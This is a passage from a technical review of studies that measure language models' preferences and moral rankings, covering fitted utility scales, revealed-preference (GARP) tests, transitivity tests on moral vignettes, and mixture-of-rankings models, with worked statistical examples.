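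A very crude scale can reach an accuracy of 92 per cent. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five grades of 100, from terrible to wonderful. It always chooses the outcome from the higher grade, but its choices within a grade have nothing to do with the fitted scale. About 80 per cent of random pairs come from different grades, and the scale predicts all of those choices correctly. It also predicts half of the other 20 per cent correctly by luck, for a total of 90 per cent. With ten grades of 50, the total would be 95 per cent.

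The checks on wording have the same weakness. Two scales that agree on the five grades but order the outcomes within each grade independently have a correlation of 0.96 if the scores are evenly spaced. A high correlation across languages therefore shows that the model also ranks asteroids below horses in Arabic, but it is weak evidence about finer distinctions.

Reporting results for close pairs separately could reveal this problem. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because even a perfect scale does little better than chance on outcomes the model values almost equally. It would be better to compare predicted and observed rates. If the scale predicts 55 per cent for an outcome and the model chooses it in 9 of 20 answers, the accuracy measure counts the prediction as wrong, although the difference is well within sampling error. If the model chooses it in 19 of 20, the prediction counts as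 correct, although a true rate of 55 per cent would produce a result that high only about once in 9,000 tries. Many of the pairs Mazeika and colleagues used for fitting are close, so they could run this check by holding some of them out.

### A second value that accuracy would miss

A scale can also fail for only one kind of outcome. Suppose 25 of the 500 outcomes involve AI systems that treat patients, and these outcomes differ in how many people the system cures and how easily its operators can switch it off. The model goes by how many people benefit when it compares one of these outcomes with any of the other 475, but when it compares two of the 25, it chooses the one that leaves the operators more control.

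This produces cycles. Let X be an AI system that cures 1,000 people and cannot be switched off, Y an AI system that cures 100 people and can be switched off, and Z a vaccine that saves 500 people. The model prefers X to Z and Z to Y because more people benefit, but it prefers Y to X because Y can be switched off. A fitted scale will place the AI outcomes by the number of people cured, since nearly all the comparisons involve the 475 other outcomes. Suppose the scale then predicts 94 per cent of ordinary choices but does no better than chance when the model chooses between two AI outcomes.

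| Held-out pairs | Number of possible pairs | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| At most one AI outcome | 124,450 | 94% |
| Two AI outcomes | 300 | 50% |
| All pairs | 124,750 | 93.9% |

The second value lowers the scale's overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Counting cycles would not reveal it either, because only 0.7 per cent of all sets of three outcomes contain two or more AI outcomes. Even if 100 of the 500 outcomes were AI outcomes, the scale would still predict 92.3 per cent of all choices, slightly more than it predicts for GPT-4o.

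Yet the choices the scale gets wrong are the ones a safety researcher would most want to predict. Testing them separately would quickly reveal the failure. In a sample of 50 pairs of AI outcomes, the scale would predict about 25 choices correctly, compared with about 47 if it worked as well there as it does elsewhere. Nothing in the study suggests that GPT-4o chooses like this, but an overall accuracy of 92 per cent cannot rule it out.

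### Seror's test against random choice

Random choice is an easy benchmark to beat for a model that can read the options. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) uses the same benchmark, but in a setting where most models fail to beat it.

Seror asked 39 models to rate five moral statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits greatly. After an unrestricted first round, each model had 160 rounds in which it had to pick one of 100 ready-made sets of five answers. In the simplest rounds, one answer counted double and the weighted total had to be 12, so rating that statement one point higher meant rating the others two points lower in total. In other rounds, Seror subtracted some of the answers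 from 5 before adding them up, which changed the trade-offs.

Economists test choices of this kind with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars a day. On Monday apples cost 1 dollar and loaves 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each basket would have cost only 8 dollars on the other day, so Monday's choice implies a preference for the basket with more bread, and Tuesday's implies the opposite. Such contradictions violate GARP, including those that run through a longer chain of choices. For ordinary purchases, a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains them, and Seror relies on a version of this theorem for surveys.

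A related index measures how serious the contradictions are by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove them. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. The shopper scores 0.8, because with 8 dollars a day neither rejected basket would have cost less than the budget.

None of the 39 models was perfectly consistent, so Seror compared each model's index with those of 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same sets. Seven models scored higher than at least 95 per cent of the random choosers, and two of those seven passed at the 99 per cent level. This standard is much weaker than consistency. The lowest index among the seven was 0.333, which means shrinking the budgets to a third. About two of the 39 models should pass at the 95 per cent level by luck, so the seven passes are evidence that some of the models choose systematically, but not that all seven do.

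Seror has good reasons to compare the models with random choosers. One model said it picked at random because it had no personal preferences, and several took "Option 1" every time, which amounts to choosing at random because each list was in random order. The low scores may also understate the models' consistency, since the 100 sets often left out the one a model would have liked best. Even so, the fitted preferences don't look very informative. For the seven models that passed, the estimated ideal answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06, near the neutral 2.5. Largely random picks would also average about 2.5, because the rounds favour high and low answers equally.

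Capability does not seem to explain which models passed. One of the seven that did was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with one of the lowest MMLU scores in the study by Mazeika and colleagues. The options being compared probably matter more. Choosing between a horse and an asteroid is easy, but finding the best of 100 lists of five digits is hard, and a model can fail at it without having contradictory values.

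### Objections to reading the scale as the model's values

Critics have mostly attacked the finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues got this figure by fitting scores to outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries are saved. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a study of cultural preferences in language models, attributes such findings to the lack of a neutral answer. In one experiment, GPT-4o compared the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle every time. When the researchers removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared. They conclude that the answers depend largely on how the question is asked.

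But if GPT-4o were indifferent, its forced choices should split evenly once the order of the options is averaged out, and no ranking should appear. The ranking is therefore evidence of some leaning. Mazeika and colleagues also expect the discrepancy between forced choices and neutral answers, since they say a model may deny preferring one country when asked outright even though its choices imply that it does. The neutral answers could mean that the leaning is weak, or that training has taught the model to answer with equal treatment whenever it can.

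Neutral answers are common beyond this example. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when stating their preferences. Depending on the model, 48.2 to 100 per cent of the answers were neutral. An equal preference fits on a scale as a tie, but "Depends" may not fit at all, because it can mean that the option has no fixed score until someone supplies more details. Forced choices cannot separate the two, since both may produce an even split.

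The size of the exchange rate raises a further problem. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the score of saving $N$ people:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b.$$

Here $a$ measures how much the number of people matters and $b$ how much the country matters. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. If Japan's $b$ is 0.46 higher than America's and $a$ is 1, the rate is about 1.6 American lives for one Japanese life. If $a$ is 0.2, the same difference in $b$ gives a rate of about 10. So a large exchange rate can come from a slight national bias in a model whose answers barely respond to the number of lives, although a reader who sees only the rate will naturally assume the bias is strong.

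It is also unclear how the models interpret the options. The prompt describes them as observations about the state of the world, and the model must choose which implied state it would prefer. The value of an observation depends on what was true before it. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that already assumes cancer has been cured, which might score news of a cure low. They found little sign of such distortion in practice, but they accept that scores from different models are not perfectly comparable for this reason.

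Even a perfectly consistent scale could come from imitation. People broadly agree that asteroid impacts are bad and that less poverty is good, so a model that only reproduced common opinion would also produce a well-ordered scale. Seror makes this point about moral answers, which may be consistent because the model mimics moral discourse. In reply, Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear predictors to predict each outcome's score from a model's internal activations. In the smallest model they tested, these predictors did little better than chance, but in larger ones they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted scale. The larger models evidently carry information about how the outcomes rank. But a model that imitates people could represent their preferences in the same way, and the predictors do not show that the model uses this information to choose.

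They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted score more than 60 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than another multiple-choice test, because the model has to produce the answer itself. But the choice is still hypothetical, and Zhou and Ackerman's scales, which were more accurate, failed to predict the quality of models' work.

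Finally, some values may not belong on a numerical scale. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a strict duty fits on such a scale only if breaking it has infinite negative value, and they call utilities "necessary but not sufficient" for a full account of value. Suppose a model would never deceive a patient, whatever the benefit. Software that fits scores to the model's forced choices would give deception a very low but finite score. The scale would then imply that a large enough benefit could outweigh the deception, even if the model had never chosen to deceive.

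## Moral vignettes put to five models: one ranking, several, or none

A scale that predicts most choices among 500 outcomes can still fail within a small group of them, so it makes sense to test small groups directly. Wasson, Song and colleagues did this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026). They had five models choose between pairs of moral violations drawn from sets of seven, then checked whether any ranking of the seven fitted the choices. A ranking fitted the majority choices in 36 of 60 cases, but the ranking usually changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two violations.

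### Seven violations at a time

The violations come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, which people weigh differently. Wasson and colleagues used seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each option is a one-sentence vignette in which someone violates one of these principles. For example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a man stops his wife from leaving home (liberty), and the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

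The researchers sorted the vignettes into six blocks by how wrong human raters had found them, with one vignette per principle in each block. The three above belong to the most severe block. In the mildest, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep, and a mayor says the neighbouring town is much better. The seven vignettes in each block form 21 pairs. Each model read every pair twice, labelled Situation 1 and Situation 2, with the order swapped the second time, and had to say each time which was morally worse. A choice set is one model's 21 choice probabilities for one block in one presentation order, so five models, six blocks and two orders give 60 choice sets.

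### Reading a choice from the first token

The prompt asks for nothing but the number of the worse situation. Wasson and colleagues did not collect repeated answers. They took the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, and rescaled them to add up to one:

$$P(\text{Situation 1 is worse}) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}.$$

If "1" gets a probability of 0.63 and "2" gets 0.35, the choice probability for "1" is 0.63 divided by 0.98, or 64 per cent. This rescaling changes little here, because the two labels together received at least 98 per cent of the probability on average in every model.

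This method gives the choice probability from a single request, so sampling error cannot explain any cycles. But it requires token probabilities, which Anthropic does not provide for its Claude models, so the study leaves them out. The other models had to run with reasoning switched off because the answer must be the first thing the model writes.

Earlier work gave reasons to distrust such readings. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the text answers of instruction-tuned models. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. A model may open with a word that is not a label, or with one that matches a label but is not its answer, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". The high share of probability on "1" and "2" rules out the first problem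 but not the second, though the second seems unlikely when the prompt asks for only a number.

For short answers from a fixed list, the two methods can agree closely. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared first-token probabilities with 100 sampled answers per question in four fairly small models. The average similarity was 0.98, where 1 means identical. According to the paper, this result should not be extended to open-ended answers.

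First-token readings may also exaggerate the effect of format. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had models predict people's answers to political surveys, and varied the order of the options and whether they had letters. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between first-token readings across these versions was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models had to write out one of the valid options in a fixed format, agreement rose to 0.74. Predicting survey answers is a different task from judging vignettes, but some of the instability that Wasson and colleagues found could come from reading only the first token.

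### The three tests and their results

A model passes the single-ranking test if the seven vignettes can be ranked so that, in every pair, it gives the higher-ranked one at least half of the probability. This condition is weak stochastic transitivity. The 90 per cent test raises the threshold to nine tenths. A model passes the mixture test if its probabilities could come from drawing on several rankings, in any proportions. The triangle inequalities are not enough to establish this for seven options, so the researchers listed all 5,040 possible rankings and had a computer search for a weighted combination that reproduces the 21 pairwise probabilities.

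| Model | Single ranking | 90 per cent | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All choice sets | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Each model had 12 choice sets. Only GPT-5.2 often followed a ranking decisively. DeepSeek followed one almost as often but never at the 90 per cent level.

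The choice sets followed a single ranking far more often than chance would predict. If the majority choice in each pair were a coin toss, only 0.24 per cent of choice sets would follow one. Of the 24 that failed the single-ranking test, 15 had just one circular set of three vignettes, and changing a single choice would have restored a ranking. No choice set had more than five circular sets of three, whereas coin tosses would produce almost nine on average among the 35 that seven vignettes can form.

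The most persistent cycle involved three vignettes from the second block: a staff member who interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. It was the only cycle in that block for both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. It appeared in both presentation orders, so position alone cannot explain it, and it is the study's best candidate for a real inconsistency in how models compare violations.

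All 13 choice sets that passed the mixture test also passed the single-ranking test. The study therefore contains no case like the doctoral advisor's, where several rankings together could fit the choices but no single ranking could. By contrast, Chawla and colleagues, who fit mixtures to repeated choices, argue that several rankings predict better than one.

### Why one ranking can fit when a mixture fails

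A model can follow one ranking and still fail the mixture test, which allows it thousands, because the mixture test also compares the sizes of the probabilities. The earlier rates of 90, 90 and 55 per cent, for example, fit one ranking but no mixture. Even a model that passes the 90 per cent test can fail the mixture test. If it picks A as worse than B 99 per cent of the time and B as worse than C 99 per cent of the time, the triangle inequality requires it to pick A as worse than C at least 98 per cent of the time, so a rate of 90 per cent is too low. At least three of the real choice sets passed the 90 per cent test and failed the mixture test.

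The example also shows that when the probabilities are exact, the mixture test counts even a tiny violation as a failure. Had the model judged A worse than C 97 per cent of the time, it would still have failed, by one percentage point. No experiment on people could detect so small a violation. Wasson and colleagues classify each choice set as a pass or a failure, so the 47 failures may include some trivially small violations.

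This makes it hard to compare the models with people. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the 2025 study whose design Wasson and colleagues follow, found that the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with both a single ranking and a mixture. The version with tight limits on error did poorly. But the researchers had to estimate each person's choice rates from a limited number of answers, and statistical tests allow for small violations. The models might also look more orderly if they were given the same test with the same number of sampled answers.

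### Swapping the two situations

The researchers could compare the two presentation orders in 30 cases, one for each model and block. In 26 of them, swapping the order changed either the ranking or the cycles that prevented one. The four exceptions were two blocks in which GPT-5.2 kept the same full ranking, and the second block, in which GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each kept the same cycle. In eight cases, the model passed the single-ranking test in one order but not the other.

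The count of 26 treats small and large changes alike. In the most severe block, GPT-5.2 only exchanged authority and sanctity, which were next to each other in its ranking. In the same block, Grok's choice changed in 20 of the 21 pairs, meaning it favoured the same number both times, whichever vignette the number belonged to. In the swapped order, Grok's choices passed both the single-ranking and the mixture test, with the ambassador's joke ranked as the worst violation and the man who stops his wife from leaving home as the least bad.

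A model could pass all three tests without reading the vignettes. If the researcher keeps the seven vignettes in a fixed list and always shows the earlier one as Situation 1, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list as a perfect ranking. Swapping the order within every pair will reverse that ranking. Passing in one presentation order is therefore weak evidence that a model is comparing the violations.

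Position seems to matter much less when a question has a correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option through all four places in MMLU questions. When the models answered directly and without examples, the largest difference in accuracy was 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 1.6 for DeepSeek V3.2. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, offers an explanation. Across 20 moral dilemmas, the answer format had the largest effect where a model was nearly undecided and no effect where it leaned clearly one way. Many pairs of vignettes within a block are about equally severe, so position can often determine the model's choice.

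### How averaging can create an order

Researchers often average a model's answers over several prompts before analysing them. To see what this does, Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles (six blocks, each in two orders) and repeated the tests. Four of the five models now passed both the single-ranking and the mixture test, and only Llama 4 still had no ranking. The other four all ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and no other principle differed by more than one place between them. Gemini's average passed the mixture test although none of its 12 choice sets did.

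The paper states that the averaged rankings match none of the individual choice sets. This is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but the paper's results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it followed in the fourth block, in both presentation orders.

A small invented example shows how averaging can produce a ranking that no choice set contains:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices | Mixture test |
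|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | cycle | fails |
| Set 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | opposite cycle | fails |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A, B, C | passes |

In Set 1, the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. In Set 2, it makes the opposite choice in every pair. The average of the two sets favours A over B, B over C, and A over C, each at 60 per cent, which looks like a mild but consistent ranking. Averaging opposite results pulls the probabilities towards one half, where the mixture test is easy to pass, and a model at exactly one half on every pair always passes it.

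An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so if every choice set passes this test, their average does too. Averaging sets that fail can also produce a pass. In the single-ranking test, however, sets that each pass can have an average that fails. Wasson and colleagues give an example using the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C. One set has 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which fits the ranking A, B, C, and another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits B, C, A. Their average is 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which is a cycle.

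The same problem affects research on people. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* points out that a group's pooled preferences may resemble no member's, and that a larger sample does not fix this. Averaging can also make consistent people look inconsistent, but researchers disagree about how often that has happened. One team suggested in 2016 that some reported violations of rationality resulted from aggregation. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) rejected this explanation of their own results in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*.

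### Is the averaged ranking an illusion?

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking illusory, but they average over both presentation orders and blocks, which should be considered separately. Averaging over presentation orders can remove an effect that has nothing to do with morality. Suppose a model judges X worse than Y 80 per cent of the time when X comes first and 40 per cent when X comes second. The average of 60 per cent is a fair estimate of its leaning if putting X first raises the rate as much as putting it second lowers it. Averaging over blocks combines choices between different vignettes. A model may reasonably judge killing cats worse than graffiti in one block and disobedience worse than rough handling in another.

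An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles like Tversky's, pooling only the two orders before testing for transitivity. It found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 tests. This low count doesn't establish that the models had stable rankings, because the pooling may have hidden position effects and the test could also return an inconclusive result. The moral study tests only the average over all 12 choice sets, so it doesn't show whether averaging the two orders within each block would have been enough to produce a ranking.

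The averaged ranking is also unlikely to be an accident, since four models from different developers have nearly the same one. The vignettes themselves may explain the agreement. Human severity ratings, averaged over the six blocks, give this order: physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The averaged rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini differ from it only in swapping emotional care and liberty. The models may therefore agree with people about how bad these particular acts are, without giving physical care special priority as a principle.

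### One vignette cannot stand for a principle

Each block has only one vignette per principle, so a change in the ranking from block to block could come from the principle, the vignette or both. GPT-5.2 ranked sanctity first in the third block, where a woman has intimate relations with a dead loved one, but fifth in the original order of the first block, where a drunk elderly man propositions people in a bar. Judging the woman's act much worse than the man's is not inconsistent.

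A model may also respond to a different issue in a vignette from the one the researchers intended. In the mildest block, the sanctity vignette is about a gay man in a gay bar who offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink. People rated it the second-worst violation in that block, but GPT-5.2 put it sixth in one order and last in the other. The difference could easily reflect how the model treats sexual orientation rather than how much weight it gives to sanctity.

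*Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a study of people that draws on the same set of vignettes, used three for each principle and measured how well the answers agreed. Including several vignettes per principle in each block would let researchers check whether a model treats them as violations of the same principle. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish this. Their transitivity tests do not depend on it, because a cycle among three vignettes violates transitivity whatever they represent.

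### Would reasoning help?

All five models answered without reasoning first, which could matter even if reasoning rarely changes a verdict. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off and on. Depending on the model, the verdict changed in 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios. A rate of 5 per cent would change about one choice in a set of 21, which is enough to remove the only cycle or create one.

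Some evidence suggests that the net effect is positive. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used additional reasoning tokens followed axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, much more closely. In Huang's study, reasoning reduced some effects of format but not others. Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words and used another model to classify them. These classifications agreed well with separate numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87), so a model's moral leanings may be more stable than its forced choices suggest.

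### What the failures imply about moral values

Wasson and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which involves weighing the values at stake. They argue that a model needs a ranking to weigh moral values, but that having one is not sufficient. Grok's reversed ranking illustrates the second point.

It is more doubtful that moral weighing requires a ranking. Tversky proved that a chooser who weighs every attribute can still have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle among three vignettes therefore rules out one fixed score for each vignette, but it doesn't show that the model ignored their moral content. The effect of presentation order is better evidence against moral weighing, because the moral content is the same in both orders.

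The results are evidence against describing any of these models by one fixed ranking of moral principles that governs its individual choices. They don't show whether a more limited ranking exists within each block once position effects are removed. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities for all 60 choice sets, so anyone could average them across the two orders within each block and rerun the tests.

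## Seven open-weight models on four tasks: testing several latent orderings

Wasson and colleagues found little sign that models draw on several consistent rankings when they choose, but Chawla and colleagues argue that models behave as if they do. Chawla's team gave seven models four sets of comparisons and found that several orderings often predicted the choices better than one. Their evidence against a Bradley-Terry scale is strong, but their evidence for several orderings is weaker. A single scale with some very noisy options could produce similar data, and their method also finds several orderings of American cities by population.

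### Fifty options in each task

Two of the tasks concern taste or morality. The model picks the funnier of two jokes in one, and in the other it decides which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. The pedestrians are characters from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on such dilemmas. The other two tasks have correct answers. The model picks which of two US cities has more people in one, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life in the other.

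Each task has 50 options, and every model compared all 1,225 pairs. The seven open-weight models range from 7 billion parameters (OLMo 3) to 35 billion (Qwen 3.6). Chawla and colleagues used four system prompts per task (two wordings, each with and without a role such as "professional comedian"). They showed every pair in both orders, sampled several answers each time, and labelled the options with random letters. They let reasoning models reason before answering. For the Moral Machine, they also analysed the votes of human participants.

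### The strong-transitivity deficit

Their test measures how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. They rank the 50 options by average win rate, then take every set of three, with $i$ the highest-ranked option, $j$ the middle one and $k$ the lowest. If $T$ is the collection of all 19,600 such sets, the deficit is

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big\{\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\;0\big\}.$$

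If $i$ beats $j$ 80 per cent of the time and $j$ beats $k$ 70 per cent, then $i$ should beat $k$ at least 80 per cent of the time. If $i$ beats $k$ only 65 per cent of the time, the shortfall adds 15 percentage points to the sum, while a rate of 85 per cent adds nothing.

Some deficit will appear by chance even if the true rates satisfy the condition, because only shortfalls count toward it. Chawla and colleagues therefore estimate how large a deficit sampling error alone would produce. They fit a curve that predicts the rate for each pair from the gap between the two options' average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls as the gap grows and equals one half when the gap is zero. They then use the predicted rates to simulate 1,000 data sets, each with the same number of answers per pair as the real one, and compute the deficit in each.

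The real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. Pooling different prompts could have caused this, but the excess remained significant throughout when the test was repeated within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. Its size varied greatly. For OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine, the median excess over the eight combinations was 9.2 percentage points. For Qwen 3.6 on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which has no practical importance and is statistically significant only because there are so many comparisons.

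These controls leave one possible artefact. According to the published algorithm, the researchers drew two letters for each pair and kept them for all the prompts, so within one prompt and one order, a pair always appears with the same letters. Suppose a model values three options equally but slightly prefers some letters. It might choose the first option over the second 60 per cent of the time, the second over the third 60 per cent, and the first over the third only 40 per cent, a shortfall of 20 points caused only by the letters. Drawing new letters for every request would remove the problem. The researchers mention a control for labels but did not run it.

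The simulations also cover fewer models than the description "any random utility model" suggests. Suppose 48 options have Bradley-Terry scores close to 0 and the other two have scores of 5 and 8. The top option beats the runner-up 95 per cent of the time, but their average win rates differ by only about 2.5 percentage points, because both beat nearly everything else. Two of the 48 options with the same gap in average win rate would split about 52 to 48. No single curve relating that gap to the chance of winning can give both results. This need not cause false alarms, since data from such a scale would satisfy strong transitivity anyway, but it makes the p-values approximate.

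### One scale with unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues assume that every random utility model satisfies strong transitivity, so they conclude that no single ordering can explain these violations. In all the models that *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists as strongly transitive, the choice rate depends only on the difference between two scores. But a Thurstonian scale with unequal variances, like the one that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, can violate strong transitivity.

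The resulting deficit can be large. If A, B and C have means of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, A beats B 92 per cent of the time, B beats C 51 per cent and A beats C 64 per cent. The three options contribute 28 points to the deficit, although C's value simply varies widely, perhaps because the model knows little about C or its description is ambiguous.

Violations like this are common in people and need not involve values. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. They picked a slightly larger rectangle 85 per cent of the time over one of similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time over one of a different shape. The two smaller rectangles had equal areas, and the inmates split evenly between them. Although area puts all three rectangles on one scale, strong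 transitivity fails because different shapes are harder to compare.

The same may be true of the pedestrians. Each option in the Moral Machine task combines a type of person with a crossing signal, so some pairs differ only in the signal. A model might find it easy to choose between a girl crossing legally and a girl crossing on red, but hard to choose between either girl and a doctor. In a Thurstonian model, this would appear as correlated noise. The two girls' scores would rise and fall together from one choice to the next, so the difference between them would stay stable. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from several orderings.

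Moderate transitivity is a more suitable test. He and Natenzon show that Thurstonian models satisfy it whatever their variances, even when the noise is correlated (though not perfectly). The example passes because A beats C 64 per cent of the time, which is more than the smaller of the other two rates (51 per cent). If a model's choices failed this test by more than sampling error allows, no Thurstonian scale could explain them.

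Chawla and colleagues give no such figures for their controlled comparisons. But their example of a violation is a cycle, which is worse than a failure of strong transitivity. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. If the true rates form this cycle, they rule out any Thurstonian scale. However, this is only one of 19,600 sets of three, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. Someone would have to count such cycles and compare the number with what a well-fitting Thurstonian scale would produce by chance.

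### Fitting several orderings

To model several orderings, Chawla and colleagues combine up to five Bradley-Terry scales, which they call components. For each comparison, the model first draws component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Then, with probability $\alpha_k$, it tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it follows that component's scores $\theta$:

$$p_{ij}=\sum_{k}\pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

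They added the coin toss because models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases or state that they are picking at random. Suppose the coin decides 20 per cent of choices, and an option leads by 2 units in a component with a weight of 70 per cent but trails by 1 unit in one with a weight of 30 per cent. With the coin toss included, the option is chosen 80 per cent of the time under the first component and 32 per cent under the second, or about 66 per cent overall.

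The fit always includes five components, but some may get almost no weight. The researchers therefore report an effective number of components:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k\ln\pi_k\Big).$$

Five equal weights give 5, and one component with all the weight gives 1. For the human votes on the Moral Machine, weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent give about 2.6.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
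|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

An asterisk marks a fit in which the estimation software did not settle properly.

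If several orderings caused the violations of strong transitivity, fits with more components should tend to have larger violations, but they often don't. On half-lives, OLMo 3 has a single component and a median excess deficit of 7.7 percentage points, while DeepSeek has about four components and an excess of only 2.1. In eight of the 28 fits, the effective number of components is 1.00. A single component with a coin toss always satisfies strong transitivity, yet all eight data sets failed the deficit test. Something other than a mixture, such as unequal noise or a preference for certain letters, must have caused those failures, and it could also affect the other 20.

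### Two rankings of whom to save

The human votes give the clearest components. In the largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, people save children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. In the next, with 26 per cent, they save law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Chawla and colleagues call these the vulnerability-protective and status-protective ethics. They don't interpret the remaining 15 per cent. Gemma 4 has only one component, which resembles the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68).

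A mixture is a natural model for these votes because they come from many people, who presumably disagree. Evidence from other pooled choices supports it. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalyses a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 per cent. Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84 per cent. Si shows that a population with four fixed rankings would produce exactly these rates, with 58 per cent ranking KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3 per cent ranking KitKat first and M&M's last, and the other 39 per cent ranking fruit snacks first. Across this experiment and one on images, differences between people explained the violations better than differences in how hard the options were to compare.

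The three rates alone would not be enough to show this, because a single Thurstonian scale also reproduces them if the noise for fruit snacks is about 18 times as large as for either chocolate. The mixture is more believable for the human data because different people were answering. We have no comparable reason to expect a mixture in advance when one model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

The components of the language models are also harder to interpret. One of Gemma 3's components favors saving a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller, and neither of its two main components matches a human ethic. Even a component with a consistent ranking might not reflect a value. If a model sometimes misread the Moral Machine question as being about whom to save rather than whom to sacrifice, the fit would produce a coherent second component with the ranking reversed. Testing the model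 with both versions of the question would reveal this.

### City sizes and half-lives

City sizes have one correct order, so several components on this task cannot reflect several values. They can instead reflect inconsistent placement of a single city, as with DeepSeek and Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States. Denver ranks third among the 50 cities, almost level with New York, in two of DeepSeek's components, which have weights of 29 and 12 per cent. It ranks 41st in the component with the most weight. Qwen 2.5's components place Louisville in a similarly inconsistent way.

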